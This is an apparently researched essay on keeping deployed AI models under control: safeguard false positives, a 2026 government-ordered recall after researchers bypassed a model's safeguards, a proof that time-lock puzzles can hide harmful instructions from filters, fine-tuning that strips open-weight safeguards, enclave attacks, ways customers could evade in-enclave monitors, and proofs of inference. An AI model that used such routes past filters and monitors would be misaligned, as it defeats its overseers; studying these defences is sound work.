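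Even 5% can mean that nearly all the people affected are innocent. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is malicious and that the safeguards interrupt 5% of sessions. Out of a million sessions they would interrupt 50,000, of which at most 100 could be malicious. At least 99.8% of the interruptions would then affect people doing nothing wrong, even if the classifiers caught every attacker. (The share of malicious sessions is invented, but it would have to be far higher to change the picture much.)

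Users' experiences also varied widely around the average. At launch, Fable passed most requests about biology and chemistry to the older model, so a biologist encountered the safeguards every day, while a novelist might never have done so. Anthropic expected this to frustrate biologists but accepted it because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

Later versions interfere less. By September, the biology safeguards acted 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards, partly because Anthropic had changed its rules to let Fable look for software flaws. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer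 requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic considers as strong as before.

Fable and Mythos share their weights, so the difference between their scores roughly measures how much the safeguards lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. In paddo's reading, Fable lost those 5.1 points to cybersecurity safeguards on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The gap was much smaller on a test of scientific research tasks, for which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable.

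Safeguards still make models less useful, for some users more than others, but this loss has shrunk while the models have become more capable. This counts against the view that an operator can make a model safe only by making it useless. However, a biologist may still be unable to use a widely available model for ordinary work if a classifier flags that work as dangerous.

### The recall of June 2026

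Three days after Fable 5 became available, the US government tested the power to withdraw it. On 12 June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Kahn (2026) reported that the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology.

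CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not call for a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the company switched both models off for everyone that night, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The government's letter did not detail its concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Fable had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write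 the same demonstration.

Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had a lot to lose from the order, and most of the public evidence that the bypass was minor comes from its own tests. According to the company, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

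The government gave way in stages, approving the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifting the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT‑5.6 to vetted partners, the German broadcaster DW reported.

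By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. In July, paddo recalls, users complained that Fable had become less intelligent, until an outside tester found that its weights were unchanged and a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

The company also made four commitments to the government:

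- early access to test models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards;
- prompt reports of serious bypasses and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic announced these in the same post but did not describe them as conditions for lifting the controls. Access to Mythos stayed narrow for longer. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still available only to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic negotiated with the government about admitting others.

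The episode is strong evidence that a hosted model remains under control however many people use it. One letter led to hundreds of millions of people losing access to a model within hours, and a correction reached all of them when the model came back. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, it could have responded to the letter by stopping further official downloads, but it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

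But the recall was poorly targeted. Because the directive went by nationality, an American criminal could have kept access and used the bypass, while a Canadian accountant with no interest in hacking was supposed to lose the model. Security teams that used Mythos to protect software lost it too. The directive also didn't cover other models that, according to Anthropic, could do the same thing. And because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, it had to cut off everyone. An operator can withdraw access selectively only if it already knows the relevant facts about its users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls for checking nationality. Such checks would make a future recall more precise, but all users would have to reveal more about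 themselves.

Part of the dispute was about how bad the bypass was, and the industry had no common measure of severity. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4. A bypass scores higher if it takes attackers further beyond their existing tools, works for more kinds of attack, needs less effort to use, and is easier to discover. The draft uses the example of Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software. A bypass that let a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but it would score zero now because every scanner detects the flaw. By this measure, controlling a capability matters less as others acquire it.

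### Telling good requests from harmful ones

The operator of a hosted model keeps control of it, but can refuse harmful uses only if it can recognise them. In cybersecurity, telling harmful uses from good ones is possible only in some cases. Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories. Some requests, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders, so the classifiers should always block them. Others are harmless, such as fixing a known flaw. The two categories in between are low-risk work, such as scanning systems that are already public, and high-risk work, such as breaking into a network to test its defences.

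Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful requests for high-risk work differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It therefore planned to block such requests on Fable until it had better ways to limit them to people it could trust. So the premise is wrong about ransomware and routine repairs, but right about much of the work between them if the operator looks only at the text.

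A mathematical result seems to go further. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no filter of a certain kind can work. In the paper, an operator has a powerful but untrusted model and uses a filter to reject harmful prompts before they reach it. While building the filter, the operator can send the model prompts and read its responses, but cannot look inside it. The filter also has to run much faster than the model. This restriction is reasonable, since a filter as powerful as the model would raise the same worries about trust, and the operator could use it in place of the model. The filter must also accept nearly all innocent prompts, because otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything.

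The theorem says that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from the innocent ones. The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to solve. In the best-known version, the puzzle-maker multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n. The solver has to take a number r, square it t times, and find the remainder after dividing by n:

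r^(2^t) mod n

Without the primes, the solver is believed to have no faster route than doing all t squarings in order, and extra computers do not help. The puzzle-maker can take a shortcut by dividing 2^t by (p − 1)(q − 1) and using only the remainder as the exponent. If p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the slow route takes ten squarings. The shortcut divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 6 × 10, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2^4, or 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and an enormous t, the shortcut still takes very little time, while the slow route can take as long as the puzzle-maker chooses.

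In the proof, a harmful instruction is hidden in such a puzzle, inside a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not. Ball and colleagues also proved related results for filters that check the model's answers, and for filters with more time when the attacker and the model share a secret key.

The theorem depends on the standard but unproven assumption that time-lock puzzles are slow to solve. More importantly, it proves only that some models defeat every such filter. The model in the proof is built to look for hidden puzzles and follow what it finds in them, and Ball and colleagues concede that it may be contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before, as in 2016, when a thief used a flaw once considered theoretical to take more than $60 million from a system on the Ethereum blockchain.

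Few developers would knowingly build such a model. The theorem is more worrying for a company that hosts someone else's model and did not see how it was trained. A developer that hosts its own model can train it to refuse, as well as filter prompts from outside. This fits Ball and colleagues' conclusion that judgement about harm has to be part of the model and cannot be left entirely to a separate guard.

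The theorem also doesn't account for who sent the prompt. An operator that gives only vetted organisations access to Mythos refuses everyone else, however innocent their requests look. But a trusted employee may turn dishonest, and careful vetting takes time. Vetting also works partly by limiting the number of users, so it restricts how widely people can access the most dangerous capabilities.

An operator can avoid some of this by restricting what the model can be used for instead of checking who is using it. Shevlane's example was a chatbot that an application developer had set up to answer only mathematics questions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a more ambitious version from August 2026, in which business customers can have Mythos scan their software for flaws and suggest repairs. These customers benefit from Mythos's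 skill at finding flaws but cannot ask it for whatever they like.

Operators can also review sessions afterwards. A filter has to be fast because someone is waiting for the answer. An operator that keeps records for 30 days can use as much computing power on a suspicious session as the model did, which would be enough to solve the puzzle in the proof. Later review would not defeat the versions with a shared secret key, and it comes too late if a single answer is enough to cause a catastrophe. It is much more useful against fraudsters and hackers, who usually need the model again the next day.

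Reviewing a model's use afterwards requires records, and many businesses do not want to leave theirs with a supplier. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system addresses this by running automated monitoring on data that stays in the customer's own cloud storage. By default, the customer's staff do any human review. A bank can use the model without showing Anthropic its clients' information, but if the bank itself is misusing the model, the people reviewing the evidence may be the ones responsible.

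## Copies that run inside sealed hardware

Some organisations will not send their data to a supplier and want the model on a machine in their own building. A customer who can read and change everything that machine runs could copy the weights, remove the refusals and keep using the model after the contract ends. To prevent this, the developer would have to deliver a copy that the customer can use only within the developer's rules.

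### What software alone can hide

The cheapest way to do this would be to use software that scrambles the model so thoroughly that the customer could run it but not understand or alter it. Programmers call this obfuscation. Under one demanding standard, someone who has the scrambled code should learn nothing more from it than someone who can only send the program inputs and read its outputs. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) proved that no method meets this standard for every program.

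The proof starts with two small programs. The first contains a long random password and a secret number. It returns the secret number if somebody enters the password, and zero otherwise. The second takes another program as input, tries the password on it, and reports whether the secret number comes out. People who can only send inputs to these programs will almost certainly never guess the password, so to them the first program looks the same as one that always returns zero. But people who have the first program's code can feed it to the second and discover the difference at once. Scrambling the code does not help, because the scrambled version must still work, and the second program only needs to run it. Barak and colleagues then combined the two into a single program, which reveals the difference to anybody who runs it on its own code.

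This shows that some programs are impossible to hide, but not that AI models are. Barak and colleagues designed their programs for the proof, much as Ball and colleagues designed the model in their proof about filters. It might also be possible to hide every program to a less demanding standard. But hiding a model's workings would not be enough, because a customer could still copy the scrambled program and run it as often as they liked, and the developer could never withdraw it.

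In *One-Time Programs* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed a program that runs once, on an input the user chooses, and then stops working. They pointed out that software alone cannot do this, since anyone can save a copy and start again. Their design therefore adds a very simple memory device for each bit of the input. Each device holds two keys, one labelled 0 and the other 1, and when the user asks for one, the device releases it and the other is lost for good. The rest is ordinary software, scrambled so that the keys for one complete input unlock only the answer to that input. In the simplest version, a user with an eight-bit input gets eight of the sixteen keys, which unlock the answer for one of 256 possible inputs.

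The same method can produce a program that runs exactly a hundred times, which would enforce a licence without any contact with the developer. But each run uses up a scrambled copy of the program, so a large language model would need a new copy of its entire computation for each run. The memory devices are also not on the market. A later blog post with the same title, *One-Time Programs* (2022), describes an attempt to use the security hardware in phones and cloud services instead.

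Goldwasser and colleagues wanted the hardware to do as little as possible, because a simple device is easier to check and has fewer ways to leak. They considered a shielded processor that decrypts and runs a program's instructions, an idea from around 1980, but thought it too complex and expensive. Intel, AMD and Nvidia now sell chips based on a similar idea.

### Protections trained into the weights

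A developer can publish the weights instead of hiding them, and try to make the dangerous behaviour hard to restore. In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model to remove its safeguards, then adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective.

Defences against the removal of safeguards have performed poorly. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a standard set of attacks on 21 open-weight models, including five with extra defences, and removed the safeguards of every model while preserving most of its general ability. They also cite a review which found that the inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps (small adjustments of the weights). When other researchers tested the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

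One explanation is that this kind of training hides a model's knowledge without removing it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to prevent models from learning biology relevant to biological weapons. They measured this knowledge with harmless questions on related topics. Their filter searched each training document for terms on a list. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The strict version of the filter discarded the rest. In a milder version, used for the last part of training, a small language model checked the rest and selected which to keep. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training.

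The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filter. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on general tests, and no better than chance on one of the two tests of dangerous knowledge. When fine-tuned on the kind of text the filter had removed, they withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of text about the length of a word), more than ten times as much as models with defences added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also quickly wore down those added defences, but it did not increase the filtered models' dangerous knowledge.

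This is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two AI chips, and a well-funded attacker could continue for much longer. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, and they answered well when the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract before each question. A defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right passage can also read it, so filtering probably helps most when the dangerous knowledge is hard to find or scattered over many sources.

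Later research has given filtering some support. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, which spares the useful text around them. Filtering had more effect on larger models, though the largest had only 1.8 billion weights. Makers of open biology models already rely on filtering. Evo 2's training data, for example, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. But how well such models resist tampering was still untested when *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) set out to measure it.

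Researchers also dispute why filtered models resist tampering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) rewrote some of the numbers in the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model without changing its answers. The altered model then relearned the dangerous material more slowly than a filtered model, although nobody had removed any information from it. Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. *DETER* (2026) instead keeps the dangerous text and uses it during training to make the subject harder to learn later.

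*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering training data as one of the most durable defences available, but an incomplete one, because researchers have not established which training material produces which abilities. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), a Chinese developer with a commercial interest in open weights. Z.AI did not rely on such defences alone when it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It first let vetted security partners test the model, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

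By leaving material out of the training data, a developer decides before release what the model will not help any user with. This does not let anyone see misuse, correct a fault or withdraw a copy. It also makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers, and it would probably be less effective against hacking, which relies on the same skills as ordinary programming.

### How a secure enclave works

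A secure enclave is a part of a processor built to stop anyone, even the machine's owner, from reading or altering the code and data inside it. Engineers also call it a trusted execution environment, and call its use confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a version that combines an Intel processor with Nvidia's AI chips.

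Suppose a developer sends a hospital an encrypted model. The hospital can copy the file freely, but it is useless without the decryption key. The developer could use an enclave to control the key as follows:

1. The processor sets aside some memory and encrypts it with keys that the hospital's operating system never receives. It loads the developer's software there and measures it, which means computing a short fingerprint of the code. Changing a single line would produce a different fingerprint.
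2. The processor puts the fingerprint in a report and signs it with a key kept in the chip. The chipmaker's certificate shows that the signature came from a genuine chip. The AI chip issues a similar report about itself.
3. The hospital's machine sends these reports to the developer, whose server checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. This is called remote attestation.
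4. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
5. The software decrypts the weights in the protected memory and runs the model. The hardware also encrypts the traffic between the processor and the AI chips, so an administrator who intercepts it cannot read it.

The approved software can include filters. If a hospital engineer deletes one, the software's fingerprint changes and the developer's server withholds the key. The developer can therefore enforce the filter on a machine it does not own. It could also correct a fault by approving only the repaired version from then on. To be able to withdraw the model later, the developer would have to write the software so that it regularly needs a new key, perhaps every week. Somebody would have to bring each new key by hand to a machine with no network connection.

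Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software is secure. A program that accidentally writes the weights to an ordinary disk would still pass attestation.

### Closed models in customers' buildings

Google already supplies a closed model in roughly this way. In *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, Shirodkar (2025) announced that customers could run Gemini models in their own data centres, on Nvidia hardware, with or without an outside network connection. Until then, according to Shirodkar, organisations that had to keep their data on site could use only open-source models. When the product went on general sale in August 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it supported confidential computing on the main processors and the AI chips.

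The protection covers the model as well as the customer's data. NVIDIA says it secures sensitive code in Gemini against unauthorised access, and Dell, which makes some of the servers, says models and data stay encrypted from system memory to the memory of the AI chips. In April 2026, the cloud company Cirrascale (2026) began offering Gemini on dedicated machines in its own data centres. Driggers, a Cirrascale representative quoted in *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, said that this was the full model and that it stayed in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

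These accounts come from companies that sell the product, and they are not evidence that the protection would stop a determined thief. But they show that a developer was willing to put valuable weights in other people's buildings. The customers have the machine and can use the model, but are not supposed to be able to copy it.

Confidential computing also has to be fast, since few customers would accept a model that ran at half speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured the slowdown on Nvidia's H100 chip. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, measured it on Nvidia's newer B200.

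| Test | Chip | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% less output, and a smaller loss with larger batches of requests |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Ordinary mode produced about 11–21% more |
| Asad and Grunseid, running models | B200 | 1–3% with well-tuned software, 30–40% with standard software |
| Asad and Grunseid, training models | B200 | 10–13% |

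The software accounts for much of this variation. Asad and Grunseid found that the AI chip calculates just as fast in confidential mode, but each command sent to it takes about 12 microseconds longer because of the encryption. In a simulation of a model producing text, each step required 181 commands and took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. Bundling the commands together cut the slowdown to 4%. Wang and colleagues advise operators to plan for 15–25% more capacity on similar machines. A bank or a government department could easily pay for that, so cost alone does not make the premise about machine owners true.

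### Hiding the customer's data

An enclave can hide the model's weights from the customer, as in the hospital's case, and it can also hide the customer's data from the provider. A white paper from Anthropic on confidential inference treats these as separate aims, and a system may be designed for either or both. According to the security expert Bruce Schneier in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), this is possible because an enclave separates who runs a chip from who secures it and who controls the data.

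Customers increasingly want to hide their data from AI providers. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Palantir and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data-retention policy. In September 2026, the Canadian company Cohere began offering a hosted service in which neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read customers' prompts. Every answer comes with an attestation report, although Kerner found it unclear whether attestation happens for each request or only when the machine starts. The service costs no more than Cohere's standard version.

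Google offers consumers a similar system, Private AI Compute, which processes data from Pixel phones on specially protected servers (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Google disabled the feature that administrators normally use to change sensitive software on these machines. The security company NCC Group (2025) reviewed the system in a project of 100 working days, including 15 for the public summary.

Such a service protects a lawyer's confidential documents and a criminal's plans equally well. If the provider of a hosted model cannot read the prompts, it cannot look for suspicious patterns, review a session afterwards or investigate a complaint. It can still close an account or switch off the model, but it may have no reason to, because it does not know what the customer is doing. The following table compares four arrangements, assuming the enclaves work and contain no monitor.

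| Arrangement | Can the customer copy the weights? | Can the provider see the use? | Can the provider withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted model in an enclave | No | No | Yes |
| Closed model in an enclave on the customer's premises | No | No | Only if the software needs new keys |
| Open-weight model | Yes | No | No |

Most people who want a confidential service have good reasons, and a legal ban would push some of them towards open-weight models. The on-premises version of Gemini includes tools that detect harmful content and keep audit logs, but SiliconANGLE describes these as tools for the customer. They help a company supervise its employees but are much less useful when the company itself is the wrongdoer.

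### A monitor inside the enclave

A provider could monitor requests by putting a classifier in the enclave with the model. The classifier would read each request and block the harmful ones without showing them to any person. Because attestation covers the classifier too, the provider would know the customer had not removed it. The customer could also verify what information leaves the enclave. Cohere plans to publish its serving software so that outside auditors can confirm it does not log or export data. A similar audit could confirm that the classifier exports only a weekly count of blocked requests.

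Designs of this kind are still proposals. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues for distributing weights widely and using hardware to check compliance wherever a model runs. Gomes thinks that restrictions without a supervised alternative drive people to offline copies and foreign providers, where there is less oversight. The plan combines enclaves with purpose-built governance chips, and Gomes acknowledges that it must deal with older hardware, carry out attestation on a very large scale and protect civil liberties. Tse and colleagues discuss a related idea, in which a published model would run only after an authorised decryption step. They call it promising but say nobody has demonstrated it on a model as large as the leading ones.

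A monitor's designers would also have to decide what it does after detecting a suspicious request. If it only blocks the request, nobody outside learns of the attempt. If it sends out only a count of detections, the provider knows that something is wrong but not what. It could instead encrypt the suspicious conversation so that only an independent reviewer or a court could open it. This would restore some of the provider's ability to see harmful use, but innocent customers whose requests set off the classifier would lose some privacy. Classifiers often stop legitimate work, so this could happen to many customers.

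A monitor confined to one machine is also weaker than an operator who sees all the traffic. Someone could split a harmful task between several machines, and no single monitor would see the whole. A customer could also keep rewording a blocked request until one version got through. Shutting the software down after fifty blocked requests would limit this, but only if the customer could not reset the count, for example by restoring the machine from yesterday's backup. Goldwasser and colleagues solved a version of this problem by giving their memory device a single tamper-proof bit that records whether it has been used.

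A monitor in an enclave would be much better than no monitor. It could apply the provider's current rules to every request, and a customer who wanted to avoid it would have to defeat the hardware or fool the monitor's classifier. A cryptographic proof about the computation might give outsiders more assurance, but it would not make the classifier better at recognising harm.

### Guarded data centres and hostile owners

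In 2025, academic teams with physical access to the machines defeated current enclaves, as Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes. Intel responded in a security notice, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), that the research does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope, meaning it does not promise that its enclaves will withstand them. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. A commenter on his post replied that enclaves are mainly useful against malicious software on the same machine, and that resisting every physical threat would require the anti-tampering measures found in specialised security hardware.

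Who is right depends on where the machine is. In a large data centre, guards and cameras protect the building, and few employees can touch a given server. Most people who might steal a customer's data are elsewhere and would have to break in through software. The enclave is designed to stop them, and the building's security helps to stop the rest. A customer of Cohere still has to trust whoever controls the building, but not every administrator with a password. The gap in Intel's guarantee is therefore tolerable for hiding data from a hosted provider, as long as the company that runs the data centre is honest and careful.

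A developer that sends its weights to a hostile owner has no such protection. The owner controls the building, can work for months without anyone noticing, and can buy more machines to practise on. The developer might not find out that an enclave has been broken, because it relies on the machine's own reports, which can no longer be trusted after a break. The premise that owners can read and change whatever they run is therefore false for an owner who attacks only through software, but largely true for one with the skill and equipment to attack the hardware.

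The damage also differs. A broken enclave in a data centre exposes the data that passes through that machine, and the operator can replace the machine. Nobody can undo a theft of the weights, even if it happens at only one site. The number of sites therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that each site has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the weights, independently of the others. With ten sites, the chance of a leak within a year is about 1%. With a thousand sites, it is about 63%, even if every owner is as trustworthy as the first ten. (The 0.1% is invented, and a hostile owner would be far more dangerous than that.)

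A developer can reduce this risk by choosing its customers, but it gives up some of the wide access that sealed copies were meant to provide. It could lease the machines and inspect them, or put them in a guarded building owned by neither the developer nor the customer. Cirrascale's service is close to the second arrangement, since customers get dedicated machines in a data centre that Cirrascale runs. Chips designed to resist tampering by their owners might eventually allow wider distribution.

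For now, a cautious developer should assume that any weights it sends to a large number of private buildings may become public. It could keep its most dangerous models in guarded data centres and deliver only models whose publication society could tolerate. Filtering subjects such as virology out of the training data could make more models safe enough to deliver. A bank would rarely need that knowledge, and anyone who stole the weights would have to train the model on it themselves.

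## Proving how a model was used without revealing the content

A hospital may accept a regulator's rules on AI but refuse to let the regulator read its doctors' questions, because they contain private information about patients. One side would have to give way unless the regulator could check that the rules were followed without reading the questions. Airport officers do a similar check with sniffer dogs, which let them learn whether a bag contains explosives without opening it.

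Trask and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, call the general idea structured transparency, which means designing a flow of information so that particular people learn what they need for a particular purpose and as little else as possible. Airport security, for example, would learn too much by opening every bag and too little by opening none. A sniffer dog can check a bag without opening it, but dogs make mistakes, and some innocent travellers still have to unpack their suitcases. Trask and colleagues argue that new technical tools allow far more precise control over what is revealed, though they do not regard the tools as complete solutions.

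### What an attestation could state

An attestation of use is a statement about what a model did that outsiders, such as a regulator, can check without seeing the content it processed.

| Question | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Which model ran? | A zero-knowledge proof, a signed log, or recomputing some of the answers |
| Did a required safety filter check the request? | A signed log, or a zero-knowledge proof covering both filter and model |
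| Was the user entitled to make it? | An anonymous credential |
| How much computing took place? | A count signed by the chip, plus recomputing some of the reported work |

The question of which model ran is the closest to a practical answer. A summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving a model's version as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. An auditor could use such a proof to check whether customers get the model that outside testers evaluated. The amount of computing is harder to establish. A proof that a model ran gives only a minimum, because the same machine may have done other work that nobody reported.

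### Proving the computation

Users cannot currently tell whether a routing service has secretly substituted a cheaper model, or whether an attacker has altered the reply. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. It could show that a particular model produces a particular answer to a particular prompt, while keeping the model's weights secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that does this.

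In outline, such a proof works like this:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that it cannot later match to different weights.
2. It runs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, records the intermediate results and commits to those as well.
3. A hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, converts the commitments into unpredictable numbers called the challenge. The provider cannot know the challenge until it has fixed its results, so it cannot tailor false results to fit.
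4. The provider uses the challenge to combine its results into a small set of equations. They hold if every step was correct, and almost certainly fail if any step was wrong.
5. It masks what it reveals with random numbers, so that someone checking the equations learns nothing about the weights.

It may seem surprising that a few equations can check billions of steps. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose the provider claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of 1,000 numbers, r, and test whether

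A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes only three million multiplications. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number p, a C with any wrong entries passes the test with a probability of at most 1/p. Proof systems use refinements of this trick that greatly reduce the checker's work. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system with an error of 2^-103, or about one in 10^31, under standard assumptions about hash functions.

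Sable leaves out the masking, so each proof reveals a little about the calculation. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, and recommends Sable for open-weight models and for auditors. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token of the reply. An optional setting checks every token against a looser standard.

Both systems' proofs apply to the whole-number version of a model, so a provider that wants to prove its answers has to serve that version instead of the one companies normally run. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, the two versions' top choices for the next token differed 13.7% of the time. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the whole-number version scored 81.8% and the ordinary one 83.2%.

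### What proofs cost

In 2025, proofs for large models were too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, on a model of the same size, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed proofs for the much smaller GPT-2 on ordinary processors. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that FlashProve is far faster, producing proofs for about 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

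| Measurement | Model | Work proved | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cited in *DiFR* | LLaMA-2, 7 billion weights | One token | 2,646 seconds |
| zkLLM, in *Towards Verifiable AI* | Llama-2, 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 seconds |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large, 0.8 billion | 16 tokens of context | 526 seconds |
| Sable, by Solberg | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
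| FlashProve, reported by Constantin | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds, averaged over a batch |

The hardware and tasks differ, so the table is more useful for seeing the trend than for ranking the systems. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token. Proofs about training are becoming practical for small models too. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proofs for a test on 512 tokens took from 16 seconds for a model with 125 million weights to 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

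Checking a proof takes little computation by comparison. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a FlashProve proof is about 19 megabytes and that an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds. The provider takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The team also proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

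Producing the proofs still takes far more computation than running the model. FlashProve needs 70 to 95 times as much chip time as a normal run, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Few companies would accept this for every request. But if a provider used FlashProve on one request in a thousand, its total chip time would rise by only 7–9.5%.

### Signed logs from trusted hardware

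Attesting to a computation with a secure enclave takes much less computing power than proving each calculation, because the enclave only signs a statement about which software is running. The signature has to come from the hardware. As Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, a receipt signed by the provider comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a way to show that a safety filter ran:

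1. A developer puts a public filter in a wrapper program, which handles everything that goes into and out of a private AI agent.
2. The enclave loads the wrapper and takes its fingerprint.
3. For each request, the wrapper runs the filter and the agent, then computes a hash of the request and response together.
4. The enclave signs a document containing the wrapper's fingerprint and this hash.
5. The user checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the published wrapper.

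The user can then be confident that the filter ran, even though the agent stays secret. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) links several such signatures. The first signature covers the model's output. The next covers a monitor's verdict and includes the first signature, so nobody can attach a favourable verdict to a different output.

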